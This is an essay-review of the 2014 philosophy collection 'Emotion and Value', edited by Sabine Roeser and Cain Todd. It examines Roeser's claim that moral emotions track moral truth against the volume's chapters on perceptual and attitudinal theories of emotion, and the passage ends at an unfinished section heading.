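# "Emotion and Value" (2014), edited by Sabine Roeser and Cain Todd

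## The book and Roeser's claim that emotions track moral truth

*Emotion and Value*, published by Oxford University Press in November 2014, is a collection of philosophical papers on how emotions such as fear, guilt and admiration relate to values. Its editors are Sabine Roeser, a professor of ethics at Delft University of Technology, and Cain Todd, a philosopher at Lancaster University who works on aesthetics, the mind and value theory. In her other work, Roeser argues that moral emotions can give us knowledge of moral truths, and that those truths hold whatever anyone believes. The volume is a good place to test that thesis because its contributors disagree about what emotions are, what values are, and how much we can learn about values from emotions.

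### Origin and contents

The papers come from three conferences held in May 2011, according to Seidman's (2015) review of the book. One of these was very probably a two-day meeting in Geneva. Its programme, *Emotion, Self and Time* (University of Geneva, 2011), lists talks by Michael Brady, Adam Morton, Greg Currie and Nancy Sherman, who all have chapters in the book. The Centre for Medical Humanities' announcement of the meeting, which has the same title, names Todd and another contributor, Julien Deonna, as the organisers. Roeser also spoke in Geneva, on "Emotions and moral knowledge", but she has no chapter in the book, which she and Todd edited and introduced.

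After the introduction come fourteen chapters in three parts. They are short, about fifteen pages each on average.

| Part | Author | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| I. Emotion and the Nature of Value | Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni | In what sense emotions are evaluations |
| | Michelle Montague | The distinctive way emotional experience presents things as good or bad |
| | Michael Brady | What the effects of emotion on attention suggest about value |
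| | Jonathan Dancy | What holds the parts of an emotion together |
| | Cain Todd | Whether fitting emotions can make values objective |
| II. Emotion, Evaluation, and Justification | Adam Pelser | Whether emotions can justify beliefs about value |
| | Sabine Döring | Whether an emotion that defies one's judgment is irrational |
| | Adam Morton | Why it can make sense to be surprised by unlikely events |
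| | Greg Currie | When emotions about fictional characters are appropriate |
| III. Emotion, Value and the Self | Linda Zagzebski | Trust in one's own emotions |
| | Nancy Sherman | Self-empathy and the guilt of soldiers |
| | Michael Lacewing | Defence mechanisms and the virtues of self-understanding |
| | Jan Slaby and Philipp Wüschner | Emotion as active engagement with the world |
| | Matthew Ratcliffe | Whether existential despair is a mistake |

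Seidman calls the introduction helpful without elaborating. As background to the volume, the publisher reports that philosophers and psychologists now largely agree that thought and feeling are closely connected in emotion, and that they increasingly study how emotions give us access to values. The publisher adds that more philosophers have been drawn to analyses of value that give emotions a prominent place. These two lines of work can conflict. If emotions give us access to values, the values may well exist before we feel the emotions, but if we have to explain values through emotions, perhaps they do not. Todd (2014) asks in a separate survey article, *Emotion and value*, whether emotions disclose values or create them. Roeser holds that they disclose them, though this is her position as an author and not necessarily that of the chapters she edited.

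### The charging bull

Seidman introduces the subject with a person in the streets of Pamplona who hears a bull coming. Fear is the right response because the bull is dangerous. Being dangerous is an *evaluative property*, a way in which a thing can be good or bad. Other examples are being funny, being shameful and being unjust, and in most of the volume "value" means properties of this kind. The bull's weight and the length of its horns are not evaluative properties, although they help to make it dangerous.

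An emotion is *fitting* when its object really has the matching evaluative property. Fear of the bull is fitting because the bull is dangerous, and feeling no fear at all would be a failure to respond to that danger. A fitting emotion can still do harm, since a runner who freezes in terror may die as a result. Tappolet and Naar (2017), in *Emotion and Value*, another review of the book, similarly distinguish between an emotion being good to have and an emotion helping us apprehend the value of something else. Roeser's thesis is about what emotions help us apprehend.

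Philosophers call the property that makes a type of emotion fitting its *formal object*, a scholastic term that Anthony Kenny brought into the modern discussion in 1963. The runner fears the bull, but the formal object of the fear is dangerousness, as it is when somebody fears illness or bankruptcy. The formal object of amusement is funniness. Beliefs are similar, since truth makes any belief correct, whatever it is about.

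Nearly everyone in the field accepts that fearing the bull is in some sense evaluating it, but they disagree about what sense. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum did much to revive the ancient view that emotions are judgments or essentially involve them, so that fearing the bull is at least partly judging that it is dangerous. This view explains how fear can be mistaken and why we can sometimes argue a person out of it. But a person can judge that something is dangerous without feeling anything. Deonna and Teroni press this difficulty in their chapter, and Isife (2017), in *Rezension zu: Emotion and Value*, a review from the University of Innsbruck, illustrates it with the difference between thinking it dangerous to live in Syria and being afraid to live there. A person can also fear something she judges to be harmless, such as a spider. As such difficulties mounted, many philosophers turned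 to the *perceptual theory*, on which emotions present things as having evaluative properties much as sight presents them as having colours.

The bull may be too convenient an example. Danger is not a moral property, and two people who disagree about whether a bull is dangerous can wait and see. Roeser needs indignation to be related to injustice, and guilt to wrongdoing, in the same way that fear is related to danger, but people can't settle disagreements about injustice or wrongdoing by waiting.

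### Affectual intuitionism

Roeser has worked on this question since her doctorate. According to her profile at 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, her 2002 thesis was titled *Ethical Intuitions and Emotions*, and she spent a term studying at Reading with Jonathan Dancy, who later contributed to the volume. She presented her full theory, *affectual intuitionism*, in *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011). It combines a cognitive theory of emotions with ethical intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are basic, meaning that we are entitled to hold them without deriving them from other beliefs, as mathematicians are entitled to their axioms. Roeser attributes these beliefs mainly to emotion, whereas traditional intuitionists attributed them to reason.

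This puts Roeser between two older views, rationalism and sentimentalism, which Hayenhjelm (2020) describes in *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?* On Roeser's account, rationalists take morality to be objective and emotions to be subjective, so they see no use for emotions in finding out what is right. Sentimentalists, who explain values or evaluative concepts through our emotional responses, take both to be subjective. Roeser wants to combine the rationalists' objective morality with the sentimentalists' respect for emotion. She also separates a weak conclusion, that moral *insight* is based on emotions, from a strong one, that *morality itself* is, and she defends only the weak one, which distinguishes her from the sentimentalists.

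Roeser's most useful short statement of the theory is *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions: Reply to Critics* (2020), which answers three commentators on her 2018 book about emotions and technological risk. Together with the 2011 book, it yields four claims.

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone believes.
2. Moral emotions are cognitive and affective at once.
3. Our basic moral intuitions are typically emotions of this kind.
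4. These emotions are fallible, and we can check them.

Claim 1 is moral realism. *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?* (Nyholm 2020) describes this as a family of views on which ethical facts obtain independently of our actual attitudes and convictions. Roeser's version is non-reductive, which means that she does not take moral truths to be a kind of empirical fact. She does hold that they *supervene* on empirical facts, so the moral status of a thing cannot change unless something empirical about it changes. For example, new facts about the effects of a technology can make it unacceptable. The dependence runs only one way, since the wrongness of using the technology changes nothing in the world until people grasp it and act on it.

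Roeser defends realism mainly because she thinks it is the most convincing way to avoid relativism. She accepts that people see a situation from many viewpoints, and that many different features of it can matter morally with no master principle to rank them, but she rejects a plurality of moral truths. She also concedes that a reader can adopt her account of moral knowledge without the realism, as Nyholm recommends. The other three claims could therefore stand without realism, though "tracking moral truth" would then mean something weaker than she intends.

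In claim 2, Roeser opposes a view common in research on risk, which psychologists call Dual Process Theory. It divides the mind into a fast system based on feeling and a slow one based on analysis, and it tends to treat feeling as a useful shortcut that analysis must correct. Roeser thinks an emotion can itself be a form of practical rationality. In a passage of the 2018 book that Hayenhjelm quotes, she calls moral emotions "felt value-judgments", gives sympathy, compassion, shame and guilt as examples, and says that through them we judge a situation "in a direct, experiential way". On this view, someone who is indignant at a cruel act recognizes its cruelty through the indignation, rather than first concluding that the act is cruel and then having a feeling about it.

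Roeser's term "judgment" recalls Solomon and Nussbaum, but she explains the idea by comparing it with sight. Our capacity to see colours lets us see that a thing is red. Seeing this normally brings the belief that it is red, unless something refutes that belief, and if the belief is justified and true (perhaps with some further conditions), we know the thing's colour. In the same way, our capacity for moral emotion lets us feel, say, compassion, which normally brings a moral belief that can also amount to knowledge. In the 2020 reply, Roeser insists that this is only an analogy and that moral perception also differs from sense perception. Her theory still borrows from both the judgment and perceptual theories, so an objection to either may also apply to hers.

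In Claim 3, Roeser holds that moral knowledge starts with particular cases. In *Particular Intuitions and Emotions*, a chapter of her 2011 book, she sides with Dancy's particularism, the view that we can be justified in a moral judgment about a single case without appeal to any general principle. But she argues that Dancy's view needs a supplement. These judgments are intuitions, meaning that we do not infer them from anything else, and we need emotions to make them with enough sensitivity to context.

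Roeser follows the intuitionist W. D. Ross, who held that we come to see general moral truths through particular experiences, and Zagzebski, who argued in 2003 that moral judgments gradually lose their emotional content as they become more abstract. Roeser thinks we fully understand even "agony is bad" only through emotional experience, though it seems like something we could know by reflection alone. Her example of a racist shows why she wants a foundation for moral reasoning. Someone who denies that human beings have equal worth can reason coherently from that premise, but the premise is wrong. She writes that argument may not move him, but an appeal to compassion might.

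Because of claim 4, Roeser's theory does not justify simply trusting one's gut. She calls emotions a fallible but important source of knowledge and accepts that they go wrong more often in complex situations and dilemmas, but adds that the same is true of reasoning. Her ways of checking emotions include having emotions about them, such as shame at one's envy, deliberating with people who see the matter differently, and engaging with works of art. Agreement does not guarantee that an emotion is correct, and she thinks it can be worse for us than disagreement, because it may blind a group to an error that all its members share. An emotion has to meet the standard of the moral truth itself. Hayenhjelm doubts that the checking can work, because nobody can inspect that truth separately and compare the emotion with it.

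### Why "paradigmatically"

Roeser usually says that moral emotions "paradigmatically" track moral truths, rather than "always", because emotions are fallible. Hayenhjelm at one point reconstructs her as holding that *only* emotions track moral truths. Roeser replied that this was too strong, because whether emotions are a source of moral knowledge depends on the agent and the circumstances. Nobody has to be in an emotional state to do abstract ethical theory. Steinert (2020), in *Unleashing the Constructive Potential of Emotions*, asked whether there are also non-emotional ethical intuitions, which would make it less clear why emotions deserve the more prominent role Roeser gives them. Roeser allowed that purely rational intuitions may exist, and she called parsimony "overrated" in response to the suggestion that a single kind of intuition would make for a simpler theory.

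She has not always been this careful. In the reply she maintains that the 2018 book argues throughout for the importance of emotions rather than their necessity, but Hayenhjelm quotes its reference to "my claim that moral emotions are necessary for moral knowledge". The evidence she offers there comes from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whose patients had lost their emotional responses after brain damage. They kept their intelligence and could still make general moral judgments, but they could no longer judge concrete situations and behaved badly towards other people. This suggests that we need emotions to see what a particular situation requires, but it leaves open whether someone without them could know general moral truths. Roeser takes a similar position in the reply, where she says that a person who has learned ethics only from a book will probably be ill equipped for real cases.

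On the fairest reading, Roeser claims that emotions are the normal source of basic moral insight, that we need them to judge concrete cases, and that we may gain some abstract moral knowledge in other ways. Because this claim is about what is typical, even a hundred examples of misguided emotions would not refute it. To weaken it, a critic would have to show that moral emotions ordinarily reflect the person who has them more than the situation they are about.

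### Three capacities

Roeser thinks we need empirical knowledge, logical reasoning and emotion for moral knowledge. Empirical knowledge helps us get the descriptive facts right. Logical reasoning keeps our arguments sound and consistent and lets us generalise by finding patterns. Emotion shows us which features of a situation matter morally and what they mean for the people involved. It also lets us generalise in a way that logic cannot, by extending to strangers the compassion we feel for those close to us, which Roeser notes is especially difficult.

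Suppose a town has to decide whether to build a waste incinerator next to its poorest district. Councillors can use measurements and models to work out how much pollution the residents would breathe, and logic to check whether they are applying the same rule they applied when a richer district objected to a similar plan. A councillor who did all of this faultlessly might still see nothing wrong with placing another burden on people who already carry most of them. On Roeser's view, indignation or sympathy would make her see the unfairness, and quantitative risk assessments tend to leave out considerations like this.

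Each of the capacities can fail, and Roeser denies that emotion is by nature the least reliable. She adds that each needs its own kind of check. An experiment cannot show that an inference is valid, and logic alone cannot establish how much dioxin a chimney emits. Fully checking a moral emotion likewise takes more than experiment and logic. It requires a moral perspective, and therefore further emotions. This is obviously circular, but Roeser accepts the circle as no worse than those elsewhere in our knowledge. In her chapter in the volume, Zagzebski largely tries to show that such a circle is tolerable.

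### Reception

The American library journal *CHOICE* recommended the book, and the *Philosophical Quarterly* praised the quality and originality of its essays. The publisher credits the *Philosophical Quarterly* review to Lisa Leininger, but the PhilArchive index credits it to Mette Kristine Hansen. Isife judged the book good and enlightening for readers with some grounding in moral epistemology, the study of how we know moral truths.

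Isife also overstates the contributors' agreement by describing them as united behind the thesis that emotions help to constitute values. Most of them share only the much looser idea that emotions and values are closely connected. If they all accepted the stronger thesis, the whole volume would tend to oppose Roeser's realism. One of Isife's closing questions is more relevant. It asks whether evaluative properties can be meaningful without supervening on emotions. Roeser is committed to answering yes, because she holds that moral truths supervene on the empirical facts.

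Seidman, who wrote the most searching review, compared the volume to an unusually good conference, where every paper is worth one's time and a few are gems. He singled out Sherman, Lacewing and Ratcliffe, who write about emotions that seem to distort a person's view of what matters. He also observed that a reader might expect from the title a good deal about whether values depend on our emotional responses, but that only three essays deal directly with the nature of intrinsic value. The volume therefore offers less on claim 1 than its title suggests.

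His most consequential remark is that most of the contributors presuppose the perceptual theory, openly or tacitly, but by his count only Döring actively defends it. Their agreement gives Roeser less support than it appears to, because her own comparison with colour vision needs arguments that emotions resemble perceptions, and most of the contributors only assume that they do.

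## Emotions as perceptions of value

Four chapters of the volume bear on whether emotions are enough like perceptions to give us knowledge. Adam Pelser argues that emotions justify beliefs about value the way sight justifies beliefs about colour. Sabine Döring answers the best-known objection to this comparison, Michelle Montague revises the comparison, and Michael Brady uses it to try to work out what value is. Their general approach is still the leading one. Grzankowski, in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, calls the view that emotions represent values dominant.

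### From horror to belief

In his Baylor University doctoral dissertation, *Emotion, evaluative perception, and epistemic goods*, Pelser (2011) argued that emotions are perceptions of value and can justify beliefs. His chapter defends the second claim in roughly these steps.

1. Emotions have the structure of sense perceptions. They come over us unbidden, they are about something, and they have content. Fear of a dog, for instance, presents the dog as a threat.
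2. They also function like sense perceptions. They give rise to beliefs without being beliefs, and without any inference. Someone who laughs at a joke does not have to reason her way to the belief that it is funny.
3. Sense perceptions justify the beliefs we form in this way, unless something casts doubt on them.
4. Emotions can therefore justify the beliefs we form from them.

Pelser uses "justification" to mean support for the truth of a belief, whatever its practical or moral merits. The support is *non-inferential*, meaning that it comes directly from the experience and not from other beliefs. Isife adds that the emotion and the belief must have the same content. Fear can support the belief that a dog is a threat, but not that it is ugly.

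The last step is the weak point, because two things can be alike in many ways and still differ in the one that matters. Pelser supports it with cases in which he thinks emotion best explains why a belief is justified, such as the belief that the Holocaust was an abominable injustice. In his view, a person who feels moral horror at the Holocaust needs no argument for this belief, because the horror is itself a good reason to hold it. This case is closer to Roeser's concerns than jokes or dogs are, but it doesn't isolate what the emotion contributes. Someone who felt nothing could reach the same belief from the historical facts and the conviction that mass murder is unjust. Most people who feel the horror share that conviction, so it is hard to tell how much of their justification comes from the horror.

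Pelser also thinks that without emotions we might not even form some of our evaluative concepts. Seidman explains this with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen any. A person who could not feel amusement might believe that a joke was funny because her friends had said so, but her relation to funniness would be like Mary's to red. The comparison is persuasive, but it doesn't support the claim about justification, because Mary knows that ripe tomatoes are red. She lacks acquaintance with redness, and perhaps a full understanding of it. This is close to Roeser's remark that we fully understand "agony is bad" only through emotional experience, but it leaves open how we come to know that agony is bad.

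### The feel of value

In *Evaluative Phenomenology*, Michelle Montague (2014) makes a similar point with Data, the android in *Star Trek* who has no emotions. Data may be able to say that a friend's death is bad, but he cannot experience its badness as a grieving person does. Montague argues that this experience has a feel that neither judgments nor ordinary perceptions have. On her view, emotions represent things "in an evaluative way", and we attribute evaluative properties to things because we are aware of experiencing them in this way.

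She does not think the feel of an emotion reduces to bodily sensation. Sadness often brings a kind of fatigue, but *Emotion and Evaluative Phenomenology*, a philosophy blog post defending the same view, distinguishes this fatigue from the "psychic deflation" peculiar to sadness. The feel also varies in fine ways within a single kind of emotion. Anger ranges from annoyance to rage, and anger at a threatening neighbour feels different from anger at the threat of terrorism.

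Of the four chapters, Montague's most directly supports Roeser's claim that moral emotions are both cognitive and affective. If Montague is right, a person represents something as bad through the feeling itself, not through a separate, unemotional judgment. Her chapter gives much less support to moral realism. She holds that we experience properties such as being sad or disgusting as objective, but a philosopher who thinks we project values onto the world could agree that we experience them this way.

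### Good moods and organic unity

Brady begins with a problem for his view that emotions help us learn about value by holding our attention on their objects. A frightened walker keeps watching a snake, and so learns more about the threat. But psychologists have reported that negative moods and emotions narrow attention, while positive ones broaden it, so that people take in a whole scene at the expense of its details. If happiness broadens attention, it is not obvious how it could help us examine what we are happy about. Brady replies by distinguishing the attention that is part of an emotion from the attention the emotion causes afterwards. Good news can lead a person to think about many other things while her happiness remains focused on the news.

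Brady then uses the same evidence for a more ambitious purpose, to support Robert Nozick's theory of intrinsic value. Nozick proposed in 1981 that the value a thing has in itself is its degree of *organic unity*, roughly the extent to which it binds diverse parts into a whole. Brady extends the perceptual theory from emotions to moods, so that a person in a good mood sees the world as good. If Nozick is right, she sees it as a place where "diverse elements are unified and integrated", and to see that she has to attend to the whole. Nozick's theory would thus explain why good moods broaden attention.

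The argument is ingenious, but there is a simpler explanation. Threats require close attention and safety leaves attention free, which would produce the same pattern whatever value is. The pattern may also be too crude. Mitchell, in *Emotion and Attention*, points out that disgust turns attention away from its object and boredom lets it drift, so he doubts that a simple contrast between seeing things as good and as bad can explain how emotions direct attention.

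The evidence has also become less secure. Some psychologists think the breadth of our attention depends on how strongly we want to approach or avoid a thing, not on how pleasant it is. Gable and Harmon-Jones supported this view in 2008 with an experiment in which people attended more narrowly after seeing pictures of desserts than after pictures of rocks. Goodhew, Denniston and colleagues (2025), in *A registered conceptual replication and extension of Gable and Harmon-Jones (2008)*, repeated the experiment with new pictures. Their participants rated the desserts as more pleasant and more enticing than the rocks, but the breadth of their attention did not vary with the kind of picture or their ratings. Looking at a picture of a dessert is different from being in a good mood, so this result does not refute the studies of happiness, but Goodhew and colleagues also cite several other studies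 that found no reliable effect of people's emotional states on the breadth of their attention.

In any case, Brady's conclusion would be about goodness in general. An efficiently run prison camp binds many diverse parts into a whole, but Roeser's account requires indignation to detect what is wrong with it.

### Fear that defies judgment

In 2001 Bennett Helm used *recalcitrant* emotions to argue that emotions are too unlike perceptions for the perceptual theory to be true. An emotion is recalcitrant when it persists despite a belief that conflicts with it, as when a man fears a spider that he knows is harmless. He seems irrational, but nobody thinks a person is irrational because a stick half in water still looks bent to her when she knows it is straight.

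In *Why recalcitrant emotions are not irrational*, Döring (2014) defends the theory by denying that the man is irrational. Her first premise is that an emotion makes its content seem true whether or not the person accepts it. A gorilla seems fearsome to someone who is afraid of it, and in a moral example of hers that Milona (2021) quotes, the harsh punishment of a toddler seems unjust to someone who is indignant about it. Her second premise is that to judge something is to take it to be true. The man therefore takes only one thing to be true, that the spider is harmless, and does not contradict himself. Her third premise is that only contradiction makes a person irrational, so the man's fear does not make him irrational.

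Döring can still explain why we are inclined to call him irrational. His fear conflicts with his judgment about how things are and what to do, and it may make him really irrational. Isife recounts her example of a patient who has good reason to trust an eye surgeon but refuses the operation out of fear. The patient is irrational because he lets the fear keep him from a goal he has reason to pursue.

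Seidman rejects the third premise. Someone who ignores obvious inductive evidence can be irrational even if their beliefs are consistent, and so can someone who fails to respond to other reasons, including reasons to feel or not to feel an emotion. He is surely right that contradiction is too narrow a test. But his reply counts against the man with the spider only if we have emotions for reasons, as we do beliefs. Döring could deny this, but then she would have to explain why we try to reason people out of their fears but not out of seeing a stick in water as bent.

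Much of the later debate is about whether the irrationality lies in the emotion or in what it leads to. Brady (2009) argued that it lies in the emotion, since even a fear we resist occupies our attention and inclines us to believe something we have already rejected. In *Preparing for the worst*, Armitage (2025) replies that an inclination is not itself irrational, and that a nervous flyer who boards the plane anyway may deserve credit. He develops a view that Döring stated in 2015, on which the irrationality begins when we let the emotion influence our actions or our reasoning. Suppose the flyer believes she is completely safe but, out of fear, plans her route to the emergency exit. In her planning, she treats it as true that she is in danger. Treating something as true without believing it can be reasonable, as when a lawyer treats a client as innocent while privately thinking him guilty,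 but the lawyer has a professional reason to do so and the flyer has none. This account lets Döring keep the claim that the fear itself is not irrational.

Others give up the analogy with perception. Benbaji (2013), in *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?*, compares recalcitrant emotions to weakness of will, where a person acts on a reason that she knows to be the weaker one. *Emotional Recalcitrance*, a Synthese call for papers with a deadline in January 2027, invites work on why philosophers assume that the emotion is mistaken rather than the judgment. Raamy Majeed has discussed cases where the emotion may not be mistaken. In Armitage's version, a naive dog lover is afraid of a rottweiler with a record of viciousness but cannot help believing that it is harmless. Armitage sets such cases aside because the debate normally assumes that the judgment is justified. Roeser has to consider them,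 because she hopes that compassion might move a racist whose reasoning is consistent, and this requires some emotions to be better guides than the judgments they conflict with. Döring's defence allows for this but does not help us recognise when an emotion is the better guide.

### Asking for reasons

If emotions do respond to reasons, Pelser's analogy between emotion and perception also has a problem. A perception can end a chain of justification because it needs no justification itself, but an emotion apparently does need one, as Brady has argued elsewhere. We can reasonably ask someone to justify being afraid of a dog, whereas nobody asks a walker to justify seeing an oak as a tree. Deonna and Teroni make a similar objection.

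Cowan, in *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, grants that emotions are responsive to reasons but argues that they can still justify moral beliefs. He suggests that some perceptions may be responsive to reasons too. A prospector may want gold so badly that a yellowish pebble looks to him like a nugget, and we can sensibly ask him why it does. If readers are not persuaded, Cowan is willing to say that emotions only resemble perceptions, as long as they can also justify beliefs.

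Cowan's central case is James, who reveals intimate details about his partner to colleagues at a party and then feels a rush of guilt. The guilt rests on his belief that he broke her trust. If that belief is unjustified, the guilt cannot justify him in thinking that he acted wrongly. Cowan concedes that emotions therefore do not provide immediate justification in the strict sense. But he thinks that James needs no further moral premise, because the guilt generates support for a moral belief from a belief about what happened. The case is not quite as clear as Cowan needs, because "I broke my partner's trust" already sounds like an accusation. James also believes that trust is important in a relationship, so he could easily infer that he acted wrongly.

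A further worry is that if guilt can justify beliefs, and guilt itself needs justifying, then guilt could justify itself. Cowan replies that guilt's power to justify other states need not extend to guilt itself, just as a judge can sentence other people but not herself.

Cowan's position suits Roeser better than a strict analogy with sight, because she already holds that moral knowledge requires empirical knowledge as well as emotion. It would support a modest version of her claim that our basic moral intuitions are typically emotions. These intuitions would be basic in that we do not derive them from other moral beliefs, though they would still depend on beliefs about the facts. Cowan's position would not show that basic intuitions are *typically* emotions, since he argues only that emotions are one source of such justification.

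Mitchell, in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, denies that it is always appropriate to ask for reasons for an emotion. Once we know that a mourner has lost someone close to her, it is out of place to ask why she is sad about the death. He accepts that the question is usually appropriate, and attributes this to the many ways emotions can go wrong. Fear, for example, presents a thing as dangerous to the person who feels it, so she can be mistaken about the thing or about its relation to her. The more ways an emotion can go wrong, the more often it makes sense to ask for reasons, but it does not follow that an emotion can never settle the matter.

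The example of the mourner supports Roeser less than it seems to. Nobody disputes the mourner's own loss, whereas an indignant person accuses someone else, who may well demand reasons. Mitchell considers guilt, shame and fear more open to distortion than empathy with a suffering friend, because they put the person's own concerns in the foreground. By his reasoning, Roeser would have to check shame and guilt more carefully than sympathy and compassion.

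### What gives an emotion its authority

If emotions can justify beliefs, the natural explanation is how they feel. Harrison (2020), in *The prospects of emotional dogmatism*, argues that how an emotion feels is not enough. She adapts an example of Brady's in which a job interviewer has a feeling that a candidate is untrustworthy. Suppose the candidate is a woman and the feeling comes from the interviewer's unnoticed bias against women. It may feel just like the suspicion of a shrewd interviewer who has picked up on real signs of dishonesty. If the feel were enough, both interviewers would have the same justification.

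A defender could accept this result but add that the justification is only provisional, and that the biased interviewer would lose it on discovering the bias. Harrison replies with the case of a woman who moves into a racist community and, wanting to fit in, trains herself to find members of certain ethnic groups suspicious. She has reason to discount her suspicions while she remembers doing this, but on the defender's view they would begin to justify her beliefs once she forgot. It would be odd if forgetting could make a belief better justified.

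The defender might instead require that the emotion also make the person seem aware of whatever makes the belief true. Harrison thinks this would count either too many beliefs as justified or too few. If untrustworthiness itself makes the belief true, the biased interviewer meets the requirement, because she seems to be aware of it. If ordinary features such as evasive answers make it true, she fails, but so do most people who are in awe of a painting and cannot identify the features that make it beautiful.

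Harrison does not conclude that emotions justify nothing, and a year later, in *Affective justification* (2021), defended the view that they can justify beliefs about value. Cowan mentions an alternative based on reliability, on which an emotion would justify a belief because the process behind it usually gets values right, however the emotion feels. This would distinguish the shrewd interviewer from the biased one, but someone would have to show that the process is reliable, and that depends greatly on the emotion.

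We can check whether a fear of dogs is warranted by counting bites. With amusement there may be little to check, if being funny is largely a matter of making people laugh. Wrongness, as Roeser understands it, differs from both, because we cannot establish it by counting and everybody could be mistaken about it. Arguments about dogs and jokes can therefore show that a state can be felt and still represent the world, which supports her claim that moral emotions are both cognitive and affective, but they do not show that indignation is good evidence of injustice. The Holocaust and the punished toddler are moral examples, but almost everyone already agrees about them, and Roeser wants emotions to guide decisions about risky technologies, where people disagree.

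## Emotions as attitudes, and fittingness relative to the person

Pelser, Döring and Montague think that emotions represent things as good or bad. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni deny this in the volume's opening chapter and argue that an emotion is evaluative because of the kind of attitude it is. Todd, Roeser's co-editor, argues that whether an emotion fits depends partly on who feels it, which makes it hard to see how fitting emotions could give us objective values.

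### Two differences between feeling and seeing

Deonna and Teroni used to hold the perceptual theory. In their paper *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?*, they still credit it with explaining how infants and animals can feel fear without having the concept of danger. They could accept some of the differences between emotion and perception, such as emotions having no sense organs, but they think two others are too serious.

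One objection to the view that emotions are perceptions of value concerns what emotions can be about. Sam needs enough light and a clear view to see a raccoon, and nobody can see an abstract object. Emotions don't have these limits, since we can have them about things we remember, imagine or merely suppose. For example, Maria regrets the lack of justice in her country, and Michelle hopes that Darwinism is true. It is hard to see how anyone could perceive the value of something she is only supposing. Roeser has to address this difficulty, because people who worry about a planned incinerator are worrying about something that does not exist yet. In her 2020 reply, she says that emotions should play a part in deliberation about complex situations, including distant ones.

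Emotions also differ from perceptions in that they depend on an earlier representation of their object. A person can see a tomato's redness without already being aware of it, but she cannot fear a dog unless she already sees it, hears it or has some belief about it. This counts against the claim that emotions literally are perceptions. It is compatible with a weaker view, on which the person is already aware of the dog but first becomes aware of its dangerousness through fear. Roeser could accept the weaker view, since she holds that we need empirical knowledge before our emotions can show us what matters morally.

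### Readiness to act

Deonna and Teroni's alternative, the *attitudinal theory*, starts from the difference between an attitude and its content. Mary has looked out of the window and believes that the weather is nice. Jean has not opened the blinds and only wants it to be nice. They have different attitudes to the same content. Deonna and Teroni think emotions differ from each other in this way too. If a remark amuses Maria and irritates Michelle, they take different attitudes to the same remark.

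If fear does not represent danger, it needs some other connection with danger to be correct or incorrect. Deonna and Teroni model this connection on belief and supposition. One person may believe that John speaks Swahili while another merely supposes it. The belief is correct only if the proposition is true, and the supposition only if it is possible. Neither person has to think about truth or possibility, because these requirements come from the attitudes of believing and supposing. In the same way, fear is correct if and only if its object is dangerous, because of the kind of attitude fear is.

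Deonna and Teroni describe these attitudes as ways of feeling one's body ready to act. In fear, a person feels ready to reduce a thing's impact on her by fleeing, freezing or striking first. In anger she feels ready to retaliate, and in shame she feels ready to disappear from other people's sight. Deonna and Teroni think the readiness in fear is correct only in the face of danger, in anger only in the face of an offence, and in shame only in the face of one's own degradation.

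The account works best for fear. Readiness to retaliate does not by itself explain why anger requires an offence, because a person might also be ready to strike back at a rival who has beaten her fairly. The moral emotions raise a similar problem. Anger at an insult to oneself and indignation at an injustice to a stranger may involve much the same readiness, but Roeser needs indignation to be about injustice in particular. Deonna and Teroni acknowledge that their theory depends on convincing descriptions of many more emotions, and that how many distinct bodily patterns people can feel is an open empirical question.

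They say that their account of correctness is incompatible only with strong subjectivism about value, and that a moral realist could adopt it, as could someone who explains values through our dispositions or through fitting attitudes. They disagree with Roeser about what emotions are, since she calls moral emotions felt value-judgments, but not about whether there are moral truths.

Seidman points out that two other chapters fit the attitudinal theory well. Dancy asks what makes the belief, feeling and motivation in an emotion a single state, and answers that one consideration, such as the bull's being dangerous, gives a reason for all of them. This could also explain why a racing heart, tense muscles and watchful attention belong to one bodily attitude. It is less clear what would unite them when someone fears a harmless spider, since there is no danger to give a reason for them.

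Currie compares admiring a friend with admiring Sherlock Holmes. He thinks we represent both as admirable, but admiration for the friend is appropriate only if the friend *is* admirable, and admiration for Holmes only if Conan Doyle's stories represent him as admirable. Currie concludes that these are two types of emotion. Like Deonna and Teroni, he distinguishes emotions by what makes them correct, but unlike them, he thinks emotions represent values. His view matters for Roeser's recommendation that we use art to examine our emotions about technology, because indignation at a company in a novel may fit the story perfectly without giving us any information about real companies.

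### Whether an attitude can reveal a value

Deonna and Teroni compare fear and anger with believing and desiring, which are different attitudes. Milona, who defends the perceptual theory, thinks these emotions should instead be compared with seeing and hearing, which may be a single perceptual attitude with different contents. If Benny sees an approaching ambulance and Cassandra hears it, they are aware of the same ambulance, but only Benny's experience includes colours and only Cassandra's includes sounds. Similarly, Maria and Michelle may respond to the same remark while one experiences it as funny and the other as offensive.

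Milona also suggests how an emotion about the past or future could present a value that exists now. A person who is sad about losing her job may be responding to her present lack of fulfilling work, and a future harm can make something dangerous today. This would help Roeser with the planned incinerator, though not with merely imagined cases. Milona then challenges the view that fear is only a feeling of bodily readiness. On that view, it is unclear how fear could be an experience of danger, and so how we could learn anything about danger from it or how it could make running away reasonable.

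Müller (2017), in *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes*, agrees with Deonna and Teroni that emotions are attitudes but denies that they make us aware of values. He extends the objection that we ask people for their reasons for emotions but not for perceptions. He argues that it makes just as little sense to ask for someone's reasons for *discovering* something, though we can ask what caused the discovery. He takes this to show that emotions are responses to what we are already aware of. He adds that it would be unintelligible to say that Maria is grieving over John's death but not because it seems to her a loss of any kind. The death must therefore seem a loss to her before she grieves. If she has really grasped the loss, she cannot discover it again by grieving. If her impression is false, or true only by luck, grief based on it is no better connected to the facts. Müller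 concludes that we acknowledge values through our emotions rather than discover them.

If he is right, indignation does not reveal injustice, and our basic moral knowledge must come from whatever makes us aware of the injustice before we feel indignant. One candidate Müller tentatively offers is a direct "feeling" of value, which he distinguishes from emotion because we do not have it for reasons. Roeser could reply that this is close to what she means by a moral emotion. Müller also allows that people often cannot notice what they are responding to until they have expressed the emotion. A councillor might therefore learn from her own indignation that the plan for the incinerator had already struck her as unfair. Emotions would still be very useful in moral inquiry, though not as the original source of insight.

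### Tracking and constituting

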